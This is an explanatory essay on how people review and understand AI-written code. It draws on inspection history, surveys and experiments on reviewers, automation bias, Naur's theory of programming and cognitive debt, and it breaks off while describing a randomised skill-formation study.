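# Human Understanding and Review of AI-Written Code

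## What code review and automated validation do

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the practice to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on inspections at IBM, a formal procedure that ran from planning and preparation through inspection to rework and follow-up. In today's lighter practice, a colleague opens the change in a web tool, reads the lines that differ from the old version, comments on them, and either approves the change or asks for more work. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) takes its definition of this "modern code review" from Bacchelli and Bird (2013), who described it as informal, tool-based and regular.

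For most of that history, one person wrote the code and another read it. AI systems now do much of the writing. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a share above 80% for May 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, counting the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. OpenAI also reports 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). These figures are the companies' own, and a line count doesn't measure how much each line matters.

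People read code no faster than before, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there. Organisations with this problem can rely on automated checks for code that no one has read, or they can require people to keep understanding the software they are responsible for and accept slower work.

### The path of a change

A change usually begins as a request in words. For example, customers of an online shop sometimes see an error at checkout because the network drops the connection to the company that processes the shop's card payments. Someone at the shop writes a request for the software to retry a failed payment call automatically, making up to three attempts in all before showing the customer an error.

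The request goes to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs programs and proposes code changes with little or no human typing. The agent runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads files, issues a command, receives the output and chooses the next step, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Here the agent finds the function that charges the card, puts a loop around the call, writes a few tests, runs them and fixes whatever fails.

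The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can check before it becomes part of the team's shared codebase. The pull request shows the added and deleted lines and a description that the agent also wrote.

Each proposed change triggers continuous integration, a system that builds the software and runs its tests. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Continuous integration often includes static analysis, which searches the code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. Many teams now add AI review, in which an AI model, sometimes the one that wrote the change, examines it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they can merge. A few teams also use programs to simulate customers or to prove mathematically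 that the code has some stated property. All of these are forms of automated validation, which includes every check that runs without a person reading the code.

The next stage is the decision to merge, or accept the change into the shared codebase. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes to a project and is responsible for its upkeep, traditionally makes this decision. The team then releases the merged code to customers, often starting with a small group. If something goes wrong, the team can roll back the running software to its previous version, and it can revert the change, which means undoing it in the codebase. In an account of its own development process, Anthropic writes that the names and purposes of these stages would still be familiar to a developer from a more traditional company, though agents now take part in Anthropic's reviews and approvals alongside people.

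### A retry that charges twice

To avoid moving real money, the shop's tests replace the payment company with a stand-in, a small piece of code that imitates its replies. In one test, the stand-in replies at once and the order goes through. In another, it fails twice before replying, and the order still goes through. In a third, it never replies, and the customer sees an error after the last attempt. All the tests pass, and the code does exactly what the request asked for.

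Some weeks after release, a customer pays twice for one order. The shop's first call reached the payment company, which charged the card, but the connection broke before the reply came back. The retry loop then called again, and the payment company treated the second call as a new purchase.

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payments company Stripe, describes three ways such a call can fail. The connection may never open, in which case trying again is safe. It may break while the server is still working. Or the server may finish the work, but the reply gets lost. When a connection breaks partway, the caller can't tell whether the charge went through.

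Leach recommends an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller creates for one operation and sends with every attempt at it. If the server has already completed a charge under that key, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. The shop's code has to create the key once per payment, outside the retry loop. Code that created a new key for each attempt would look protected and would pass a test that only checked that a key was present, but it would still charge the customer twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* also notes that the company's libraries can generate keys and retry requests automatically, so the best version of this change might have been a line of configuration.

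To see the fault in the pull request, a reader would have to ask how we know that the first charge did not go through when no reply comes back. Little in the changed lines prompts that question. The loop is short and, as a loop, correct. It would do no harm around a request that only looked up an order, since repeating a lookup changes nothing. A conscientious reviewer might sensibly ask for longer waits between attempts, so that retries do not swamp a struggling server, and then approve a change that would still make the customer pay twice.

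A test could also have caught the fault. It would need a stand-in that records each charge, withholds its first reply and answers normally after that, and it would check for exactly one charge. The agent's own stand-in could not expose the fault because a failed call to it never charges anybody, so the tests contained the same mistaken assumption as the code. Test coverage, usually measured as the share of lines that the tests execute, would not have given any warning either, because the tests ran every line of the loop. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) says that AI-written tests may provide little meaningful coverage unless somebody reviews them as well.

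### The two jobs of review

If a reviewer had asked about the lost reply, the author would have looked into it and corrected the loop by adding the key. At least two people would also now know that payment calls need one key per payment. Their exchange would stay attached to the change, where the next person to edit the checkout could find it.

Review therefore finds faults before release and spreads understanding of the system among the people who maintain it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* lists benefits including shared ownership of the code, a record of the reasons behind it and the discovery of alternative solutions. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, observes that full automation would look inevitable and appealing if review existed only to find defects. The case for it is much less obvious if review is also how junior engineers learn the way experienced ones think.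 If an AI reviewer had spotted the missing key and the agent had added it, the code would be just as good, but nobody at the shop would have learned anything, and whoever later asked for automatic refunds would have no reason to mention keys.

It is hard to say how much understanding code review spreads. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) compared earlier studies of what developers expect from review and found that they used terms such as "knowledge sharing" and "learning" inconsistently, without defining them thoroughly. The evidence on how automation affects that spread is also weak. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a causal theory from practitioners' writing. It proposes that automated review undermines collective ownership and the transfer of knowledge, and also that AI assistance makes human reviewers more skilled. These are hypotheses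 drawn from opinion, and they could both be true, because helping a person read code differs from reading it in their place.

### Approval, fault detection and comprehension

Saying that an engineer reviewed a change can mean several things. It may mean only that the engineer had the authority to approve the change and did so, and that the system recorded the decision. It may mean that the engineer looked for faults and found those that were there. Or it may mean that the engineer understands the code and can explain what it does, why it is built that way and what would happen if someone changed it.

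A reviewer can easily approve a change, find a defect in it or understand the software without doing the other two. A maintainer can approve the retry loop after glancing at the passing tests. A visitor from another team who has seen the same bug elsewhere can spot the missing key without knowing anything else about the shop's software. An engineer who can explain how the whole checkout works may still not think of the lost reply, but will be the quickest to work out what happened when the complaint arrives.

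Companies often mention only that people approve AI-written code. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, quotes Pichai as saying that engineers approve this code, which leaves open how closely they read it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's category for work that Claude "leads" requires a human to supervise the work, correct its course and approve the output, but not to understand it. Cat Wu of Anthropic sets a stricter standard in an O'Reilly article, saying that engineers must, for now, understand every line an agent creates so that they can prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents. When people don't meet that standard, they build up what developers call cognitive debt or comprehension debt, the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand.

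### Whether anyone needs to read the code

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that good software no longer requires human review. An agent can take in the full file, the test suite and the history of every function a change touches, while a human reviewer mostly sees the changed lines. Agents can also write explanations on demand, which in Monperrus's view spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's passing remarks. Monperrus considers mandatory human review of agents' code the worst arrangement, because the queue grows as agents speed up and tired reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. The organisation then pays for review without getting the assurance it is supposed to provide.

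Monperrus proposes that independent agents approve most changes, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. A reviewing model may miss the same defects as the model that wrote the code. Monperrus's main safeguard against missed defects is to require several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree, and to train them to abstain when unsure. Others who favour leaving code unread rely heavily on testing how the software behaves. They include the company StrongDM, which has dropped human review altogether. The case for leaving code unread also includes fast rollback, since a missed fault should do little harm if the team can restore the previous version in minutes.

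The double charge does not refute *The End of Code Review*, which argues from existing evidence, not a new experiment. Payment companies have documented this hazard publicly, and a capable AI reviewer may well raise it. The shop might also class any change to payments as high-risk and send it to a person. Rollback would help less. After the release, checkout errors fall because most retries succeed, so the shop's monitoring shows an improvement and the first sign of trouble is a customer's complaint. Restoring the old version prevents further double charges but doesn't refund the earlier ones. Someone still has to work out which customers paid twice, which requires knowing how the fault arose.

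The opposing view is that checks cover only what someone thought to specify, and that people who do not understand a system cannot specify it, repair it or answer for it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They write about AI research, where a flaw in the code can pass into a trained model and may then go undetected. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) applies a similar standard to software in general, arguing that a team should judge generated code both by its correctness and by whether the way of working supports human understanding and accountability. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) offers some evidence that people still contribute something distinct. In the reviews it examined, AI reviewers commented more on formatting and consistency with declared rules, while people commented more on matters that have no fixed test, such as whether an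 instruction went too far. However, the files under review were written instructions for coding agents, and the study recorded how teams happened to use AI reviewers. A purpose-built reviewer might do much better.

Teams have always depended on code that none of their members has read, such as operating systems, compilers and other people's libraries, which is a fair objection to requiring that they understand all their code. But someone elsewhere usually understands and maintains that code. When an agent writes a shop's checkout code and no person reads it, there may be no one who does.

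Both camps regard an approval without real scrutiny as close to worthless. Monperrus would mostly abolish such approvals, while Bodkin and colleagues would make people demonstrate the understanding that an approval is supposed to express. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether a person can say what a system must do without knowing how it works. Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers", who state requirements precisely enough for agents to act on them. For the shop, the requirement "never charge an order twice" might have been enough. Writing it takes no knowledge of networks, and a good agent could derive the lost-reply test from it. But the person who asked for the retry did not write it, and would probably have thought it too obvious to mention.

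## What human reviewers catch, and what they miss in AI-written code

An engineer who read the shop's retry loop and approved it would not have been unusually careless. Reviewers missed faults long before agents wrote code, and how many they missed probably depended a good deal on how much work the review procedure required.

### Review before coding agents

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the demanding inspections that IBM developed in the 1970s. It recommends a team of about four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably one from an unrelated project. After a group briefing, each member studied the documents alone to understand the program's intent and logic. The team then met, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the design, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once.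 The others asked questions until someone recognised an error. The moderator wrote it down and the reading went on, because the meeting was for finding errors, which the coder could fix afterwards. Inspections of finished code worked in essentially the same way. Sessions lasted two hours at most, since teams found fewer errors after that, and inspectors used checklists of common mistakes.

For systems software, Fagan gives inspection rates of 125 lines of code an hour in individual preparation and 150 an hour in the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend nearly 60 person-hours inspecting a thousand lines, before the coder corrected anything. Inspections of one business application went four to six times faster.

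Fagan measured the result as "error detection efficiency", the errors an inspection found divided by all the errors in the product beforehand. The best-known figure comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing then found another eight per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, which gives an efficiency of 82%. In one case in systems programming, inspections found about two thirds of the errors that developers reported. About half of the errors at Aetna were in logic, and most of those were missing logic. The shop's missing key is that kind of error, so a team working this way might well have found it.

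The 82% figure is probably higher than the share of errors people catch by reading code. It combines design and code inspections, and it leaves out errors that nobody ever noticed. It also comes from a single program, for which Fagan cites an IBM marketing newsletter, and Fagan warns that IBM's own results on operating systems can't represent every situation. There is some evidence that inspection itself reduces errors. In one IBM study, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code that had gone through a looser group discussion called a walk-through. But the programs weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, so differences between the programs or the people who wrote them could explain part of that gap.

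Modern code review dropped the meetings, paraphrasing and compulsory preparation of formal inspection. Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study at Microsoft found that people expected review mainly to catch defects, but that reviews dealt with defects less than expected. Much of the benefit came from improvements to the code and from what colleagues learned from one another. The main difficulty was understanding the change. A reviewer sees the edited lines, but also needs to know why the author made the change and what other code depends on it. The pattern also appeared outside Microsoft. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite an analysis by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues that reviewers found concerned maintainability and 23% concerned whether the code worked correctly.

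Studies of this kind describe what reviewers talk about. They can't measure a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers didn't mention. They also don't show that review improves software.

McIntosh and co-authors studied the records of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two libraries for working with images and scientific data. They looked at review coverage, the share of changes that went through review, and participation, how actively reviewers took part. Participation matters because a change that a reviewer approves without comment still counts towards coverage. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 version of this work as evidence that both coverage and participation are associated with quality after release. The study was observational, so it can't establish that review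 caused the difference in quality. A team with time to discuss each change probably also has time to test it.

### What reviewers say they do with AI-written changes

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how reviewers treat AI-written pull requests. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 such pull requests. Each person completed a questionnaire with matched questions about changes written by humans and changes generated mainly by AI.

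| Share of respondents who report | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approving once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approving once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Running or inspecting tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Blocking approval while one part remains unverified | 19.4% | 43.9% |
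| Stopping the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers evidently believe they are stricter with AI-written code. More of them say they look at the tests, but fewer accept tests as sufficient reason to approve. Those answers are consistent, because a generated test can repeat the code's mistaken assumption, as the shop's stand-in did. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, the most common reason was that the agent lacked knowledge of the project (40.5%). Another 29.1% described code that looked right but contained a hidden error.

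When respondents ranked the activities that take up their time, they also ranked running the code higher for AI-written changes, and ranked lower both writing feedback and understanding the change's purpose from its description. Rahman and colleagues warn that if checking displaces discussion, reviewers may verify the change but pass on less knowledge of the system.

These answers don't measure performance, because the respondents reviewed no code for the study. Testing whether reviewers are as careful as they say would require observing them. The questions about human authors always came first, on the same page, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the contrast. Just over a third reported at least as much initial trust in AI-written changes as in human-written ones.

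### Spinellis's missing gate

Reviewers' good intentions may not be enough. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. A person who changes unfamiliar code by hand must first work out how it functions, or the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a built-in control gate. The gate is missing when a reviewer considers an AI-generated change that has already passed continuous integration, because the reviewer can approve it even after misunderstanding the code.

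Reviewers must therefore judge for themselves whether they understand a change, and psychological research gives little reason to trust that judgement. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a mechanism far better than they do. The original study tested how well students could explain everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines. Spinellis also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because judging the work takes the same skill as doing it, and infers that junior programmers are at greater risk.

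Spinellis gives two reasons why AI makes matters worse. First, language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong, whereas someone who thinks differently from a human author can often spot that author's mistakes. Second, people are prone to automation bias, an unwarranted trust in automated systems that leads them to check less for themselves. They may accept a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the system didn't point out (an error of omission).

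The essay presents an argument but no data, and one part of it needs adjusting. Reviewers of human-written code never had to pass this gate either. The code's author, though, usually had to understand the code to get it working, so at least one person understood the change when it arrived. When an agent writes the code, there may be no such person, and the engineer who requested it is just another reviewer. Spinellis's argument therefore applies most strongly to that engineer. Some of the survey's respondents seem to have noticed this problem: 16.3% wanted pull requests for human-written changes to state explicitly that the submitter could explain and maintain the change, and 33.9% wanted this for AI-written changes.

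A review procedure can also restore the need to understand the code. In Fagan's inspections, a reader could hardly paraphrase every branch without having worked out what it did, and the other inspectors had to study the material before the meeting. This took many hours per thousand lines, time that organisations using agents are trying to save.

If Spinellis is right, we would expect reviewers to accept more wrong code when it is hard to understand, and to miss the problems that an automated helper misses. There is experimental evidence on both predictions.

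### What changes when reviewers think AI wrote the code

Automation bias might also make reviewers less careful when they believe a machine wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how this belief affects reading. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, and tracked their eyes while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code came from two open-source projects, where people had written it before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled as AI-generated for some participants and unlabelled for others.

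The participants looked longer at labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time without becoming more thorough. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they used the same criteria for labelled and unlabelled code.

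This is evidence against the idea that an AI label makes reviewers careless, but it doesn't show whether the extra time helped. The label came with a prompt to compare with the code, which may explain some of the extra time. The researchers had planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but they told participants that they would not assess performance and did not count how many faults anyone found.

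*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) measured decisions in a larger experiment. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and could accept or reject a proposed revision to one piece of code. The experiment varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

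The complexity result is the best experimental support for Spinellis's missing gate. Reviewers who find code hard to follow could reject it or ask for an explanation, and the survey respondents say they often would. In the experiment, however, reviewers were more likely to let a mistake through when the code was hard to follow. This happened whether they thought a person or a machine had proposed the revision, so the weakness seems common to code review in general. Agents would make it worse mainly by producing more code, or more complicated code, than people can absorb.

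Rahman and colleagues summarise smaller studies with mixed results on labelling code as machine-written. Huang and co-authors found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine, though the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before language models. Tang and co-authors gave 28 students code that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had actually written. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. Telling reviewers that AI wrote a change therefore seems harmless and may help a little.

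### Reviewing with an AI's comments in hand

Many reviewers now see an AI reviewer's comments before they read the code. In 2024, Tufano and colleagues tested this arrangement with 29 developers who had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Developers started either without an existing review, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had prepared the reviews in the third condition, but participants believed they were automatic.

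Reviewers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those given GPT-4's comments also found 50%, although the comments already identified 42% on average. They kept most of what the model gave them and added very little. If they had found half of the issues that GPT-4 missed, they would have reached around 70%. That estimate is rough, since issues that a model misses may also be harder for people to find, but the shortfall is large. Reviewers working alone commented on 484 different lines between them, while those with GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly in places the model had already marked.

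This looks like the error of omission that Spinellis describes. One fault GPT-4 missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. A reviewer who goes from one machine-written comment to the next can easily overlook a line without one.

Even the reviewers with the complete list of issues took about as long as those who worked alone, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to the need to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Participants also rated their confidence about the same in every condition. These results suggest that an AI's review didn't help them understand the program better.

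The 50% figure needs care because most of the planted issues were things like duplicated code or misleading documentation. Only 22% of the issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects. The programs were also short, written by people, and unfamiliar to the reviewers. Today's AI reviewers should find far more than GPT-4 did, so the condition with the complete list is a better guide to current practice. In that condition, reviewers kept the comments and typically reported all the planted issues. But every comment about those issues was correct, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers would have rejected a wrong one. It also can't show whether they would have noticed a fault missing from an otherwise excellent list, which is the kind of list a strong AI reviewer would produce.

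Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. This would keep the reviewer's search independent, but the AI's comments could no longer shorten the reviewer's work.

### People checking code that AI really wrote

Most evidence on genuine AI-written code comes from people who were using an assistant themselves, so they both requested the code and were the first to review it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which participants worked with AI assistants on code that had security problems nobody had mentioned in the task. Two participants uncovered such problems.

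One of them noticed that the code for updating a user's profile wrongly took the user's identity from the request rather than from the server's record of who had logged in. Anyone could have edited another person's profile by changing the request. The other participant asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it described an attack the participant had not thought of, one meant to overwhelm a server with traffic. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that contained vulnerabilities.

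Only one of the 14 participants caught such a problem by examining the code, and another caught one by asking the assistant a good question. The sessions had no comparison group writing the same code by hand, so they do not show that AI made people less observant. Programmers may overlook security when nobody asks for it. The second participant's success also supports automated review, because the assistant could identify a weakness it had not mentioned until asked.

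Perry and co-authors compared 47 participants working on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This fits Spinellis's claim that people misjudge their own understanding. The assistant was from an earlier generation, and a current model might well produce safer code. That would reduce the harm, but it wouldn't necessarily make people better at judging the code they receive.

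*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a classroom study, covers 2,636 student sessions in which the AI's code sometimes contained a bug, either natural or inserted by the researchers. The researchers wanted to make checking part of how students learn to use AI. The inserted bugs are small and come with feedback, so the study is better evidence of how students repair faulty code than of how often a professional would notice a fault unprompted.

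### What nobody has measured

These studies do not establish what share of a current coding agent's faults an experienced reviewer finds, or whether that share is lower than for faults made by people. The labelling experiments vary what reviewers believe about who wrote the code. Tufano and co-authors varied the help reviewers received with human-written programs. Perry and co-authors, like the observers of the 14 sessions, studied people producing code. That leaves untested Spinellis's claim that AI's mistakes are harder to see because the code around them looks so plausible. The claim could be true even if labels have no effect, since a label does not change the fault.

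The reviewers in most experiments also lacked a maintainer's knowledge of the system and the context of the change. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), an observational study of ten experienced reviewers, points out that earlier studies often used small changes from systems that participants didn't know, without the purpose and conversation that surround a real change. Knowing the system should help a maintainer notice when a change breaks an unwritten rule. But real changes can also be much larger than 77 lines, and the results on complexity suggest that larger changes would be harder to review well. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences on reviews of agents' pull requests.

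Fatigue is also understudied. An experimental session lasts an hour or so, while a maintainer may review agents' changes all day, every day. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, still lists automation bias, fatigue and calibration (how well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy) as subjects that need controlled and field studies. Rahman and colleagues ask for experiments that measure defect detection, confidence, review time and reliance on generated tests together. Those measures would not cover comprehension, which the experiments on fault detection did not test either.

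One practical obstacle is that scoring reviewers requires a complete list of the faults in the code. Planting faults provides that list, but invented faults may lack the plausibility that is supposed to make an agent's faults hard to see. A better test would use agent-written changes that passed their tests and whose faults came to light only after release, such as the shop's retry loop. Researchers could give the original changes, along with human-written changes with a similar history, to maintainers who had not heard about the failures, and count how many they stopped.

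## How developers lose their understanding of code: a student team and a randomised experiment

A team can also lose control of its software without any single fault that a reviewer should have caught. Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria in Canada, described such a case in a blog post in February 2026. Student teams in an entrepreneurship course that Storey taught built software products over a semester and hurried to release features. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected.

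The students blamed messy code and rushed design. When Storey talked with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. Storey accepts that the code may have been messy too, but considers the lost understanding the bigger problem. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), a later article, adds that the students had not written down their reasons or shared them with one another.

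This is an anecdote about one team of students. Storey reached the diagnosis through conversation and had no comparison team, and we can't tell from either account how much of the code AI wrote. Students in a hurry could have the same trouble with code they wrote by hand.

Willison (2026), a programmer, reported a similar experience in response to Storey's post. Willison had been asking AI for entire new features without reviewing how they worked. This went surprisingly well, but each addition became harder to reason about, until Willison could no longer decide confidently where to take the projects next. Poor communication between teammates might explain the students' trouble, but it can hardly explain Willison's, because these were personal projects.

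### Naur's theory of programming

Storey's explanation draws on *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), in which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory and treated the program text and its documents as secondary.

Naur starts from the fact that the world changes, so people must keep changing any program they use. He then asks what they need to know to do this well, and describes two cases. In the first, one group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from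 the first group. Several of their most important proposals still ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documents discussed at length. These proposals would have added patches that destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

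The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any more documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

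In these cases, documents were not enough in practice. Naur makes the stronger claim that no documents could ever be enough, and supports it with an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a student must be able to recite that force equals mass times acceleration and also recognise that this law applies to both a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet. Naur holds that rules cannot express this kind of similarity, just as they cannot express what makes two faces alike.

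Changing a program takes the same ability. Suppose the online shop has corrected its retry loop and now wants automatic refunds. A programmer who has the theory of the checkout will see that a refund resembles a charge, because its reply can also get lost, and will reuse the existing keys. Someone without the theory might instead invent a separate way to prevent double refunds. That could work and pass every test, but the shop would then have two mechanisms for one problem, and programmers would have to allow for both in later changes. Naur observes that there are usually many ways to make a change that produce the right behaviour, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design.

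In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, though the program may keep running and producing useful results for years. The death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it, but Naur considers it impossible to rebuild from documents alone. He would rather let a new team discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

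The argument implies that the people responsible for a program should be able to explain how each part relates to the world outside, say why it is built that way, and work out how to meet a new demand. Storey's students failed this test. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests a classroom version, in which students get a change request some time after building something with AI. The delay shows whether their understanding outlasted the original session. People could pass such a test without having typed any of the code, if they had learned enough about it in some other way.

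### Whether an AI can supply the missing theory

Naur compared people with documents, which can't answer questions. A coding agent can explain a function, compare refunds with charges and suggest where a change belongs, even if the program's authors left long ago. Naur's point about rules is also somewhat weaker now, because his examples of things that rules can't capture include faces and tunes, and computers have learned to recognise both from examples. So even if nobody can write a theory down, a machine might still acquire one. An agent that could explain a program and extend it gracefully would arguably keep it alive by Naur's standard. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, argue that no one needs a complete mental model of their system.

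This is a strong objection to Naur's claim that a dead program can't be revived, but a weaker reason for people to stop understanding their software. Part of the theory is the reason the programmers chose one design over another, and if nobody recorded it, an agent can only guess at it from the code. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources, mostly by practitioners. One warns that an AI may invent a confident-sounding reason. Another notes that when an engineer leaves, some knowledge survives in colleagues' memories, notes and old messages, whereas the knowledge in an agent's session disappears when it ends. Teams could reduce that loss by saving the agent's plans and conversations.

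Explanations on demand also help only people who know what to ask. The agent that wrote the shop's retry loop could probably have answered a question about lost replies, but nobody asked. A person who had the theory would have been more likely to ask. Agents may become good at raising such questions themselves, but someone at the shop would still have to understand the answer well enough to decide what to do.

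Storey warns teams against using AI to produce explanations that nobody absorbs, because they make a team appear to understand its code and make it harder to detect when it doesn't. Other uses of AI could help developers understand the code. Some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues have an agent quiz developers about generated code and block the change until they can explain it. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for building guided tours of a system, which connect users' needs, design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI suggests stops on the tour and flags those that may be out of date, while people decide what matters and write the narrative.

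### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Developers have talked about technical debt since Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. A team saves time now by writing poor code, and loses time later because the code is harder to change. In Storey's model, technical debt lies in the code, cognitive debt in people, and intent debt in missing or inadequate documents and other records.

If the shop's programmers copied the retry loop into five places, they would have technical debt, because they would have to make any correction in all five. If they put the loop in one well-written function but nobody knew why it created the key outside the loop, they would have cognitive debt. Someone simplifying the function might move the key's creation inside the loop and bring back the double charge. They would have intent debt if no specification, test or note recorded that a customer must never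 pay twice for one order. Neither a new employee nor an agent could then learn of the requirement from the shop's records.

Each kind of debt can add to the others. People who don't understand a system make poor changes to it, messy code is harder to understand, and newcomers struggle to form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded. The debts need different remedies, though. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, but to make cognitive and intent debt grow faster. A team can clean up code years later, but may never recover a reason that nobody wrote down. To limit cognitive debt, Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release, and that developers should sometimes walk colleagues through code they did not write.

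Storey argues that a team needs enough understanding between its members to make changes safely. She doesn't expect any one person to understand everything, which nobody has ever done with large software. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly measure the debt against the work people have to do. A throwaway prototype may need hardly any understanding, while the checkout needs a good deal. Many writers use "comprehension debt" for what one developer doesn't understand and "cognitive debt" for the gap across a team, though usage varies.

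The review's 76 sources are not all independent observations of the problem. One describes engineers who blame technical debt when the actual problem is their own lack of understanding, and another describes an author who got lost in their own projects. Both repeat phrases from Storey's and Willison's posts almost word for word. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, and Storey is also an author of the review. The review excludes pieces that merely restate Storey's position, and it does not estimate how common the problem is.

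### Shen and Tamkin's experiment

To test whether AI causes a loss of understanding, researchers need to compare people who work with it to people who work without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They tested whether programmers learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them use it.

The researchers recruited the participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, through a crowd-work platform and paid them $150 each. All had more than a year's experience with Python, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow. The main study had 52 participants, 26 in each group. Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior, but more than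 half had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. One group also had a GPT-4o chat assistant, which had access to their code and could write complete, correct solutions on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible and told them that a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and nobody could use AI to answer them. It tested whether people could find errors in code that used Trio, describe what such code did and explain the concepts behind it.

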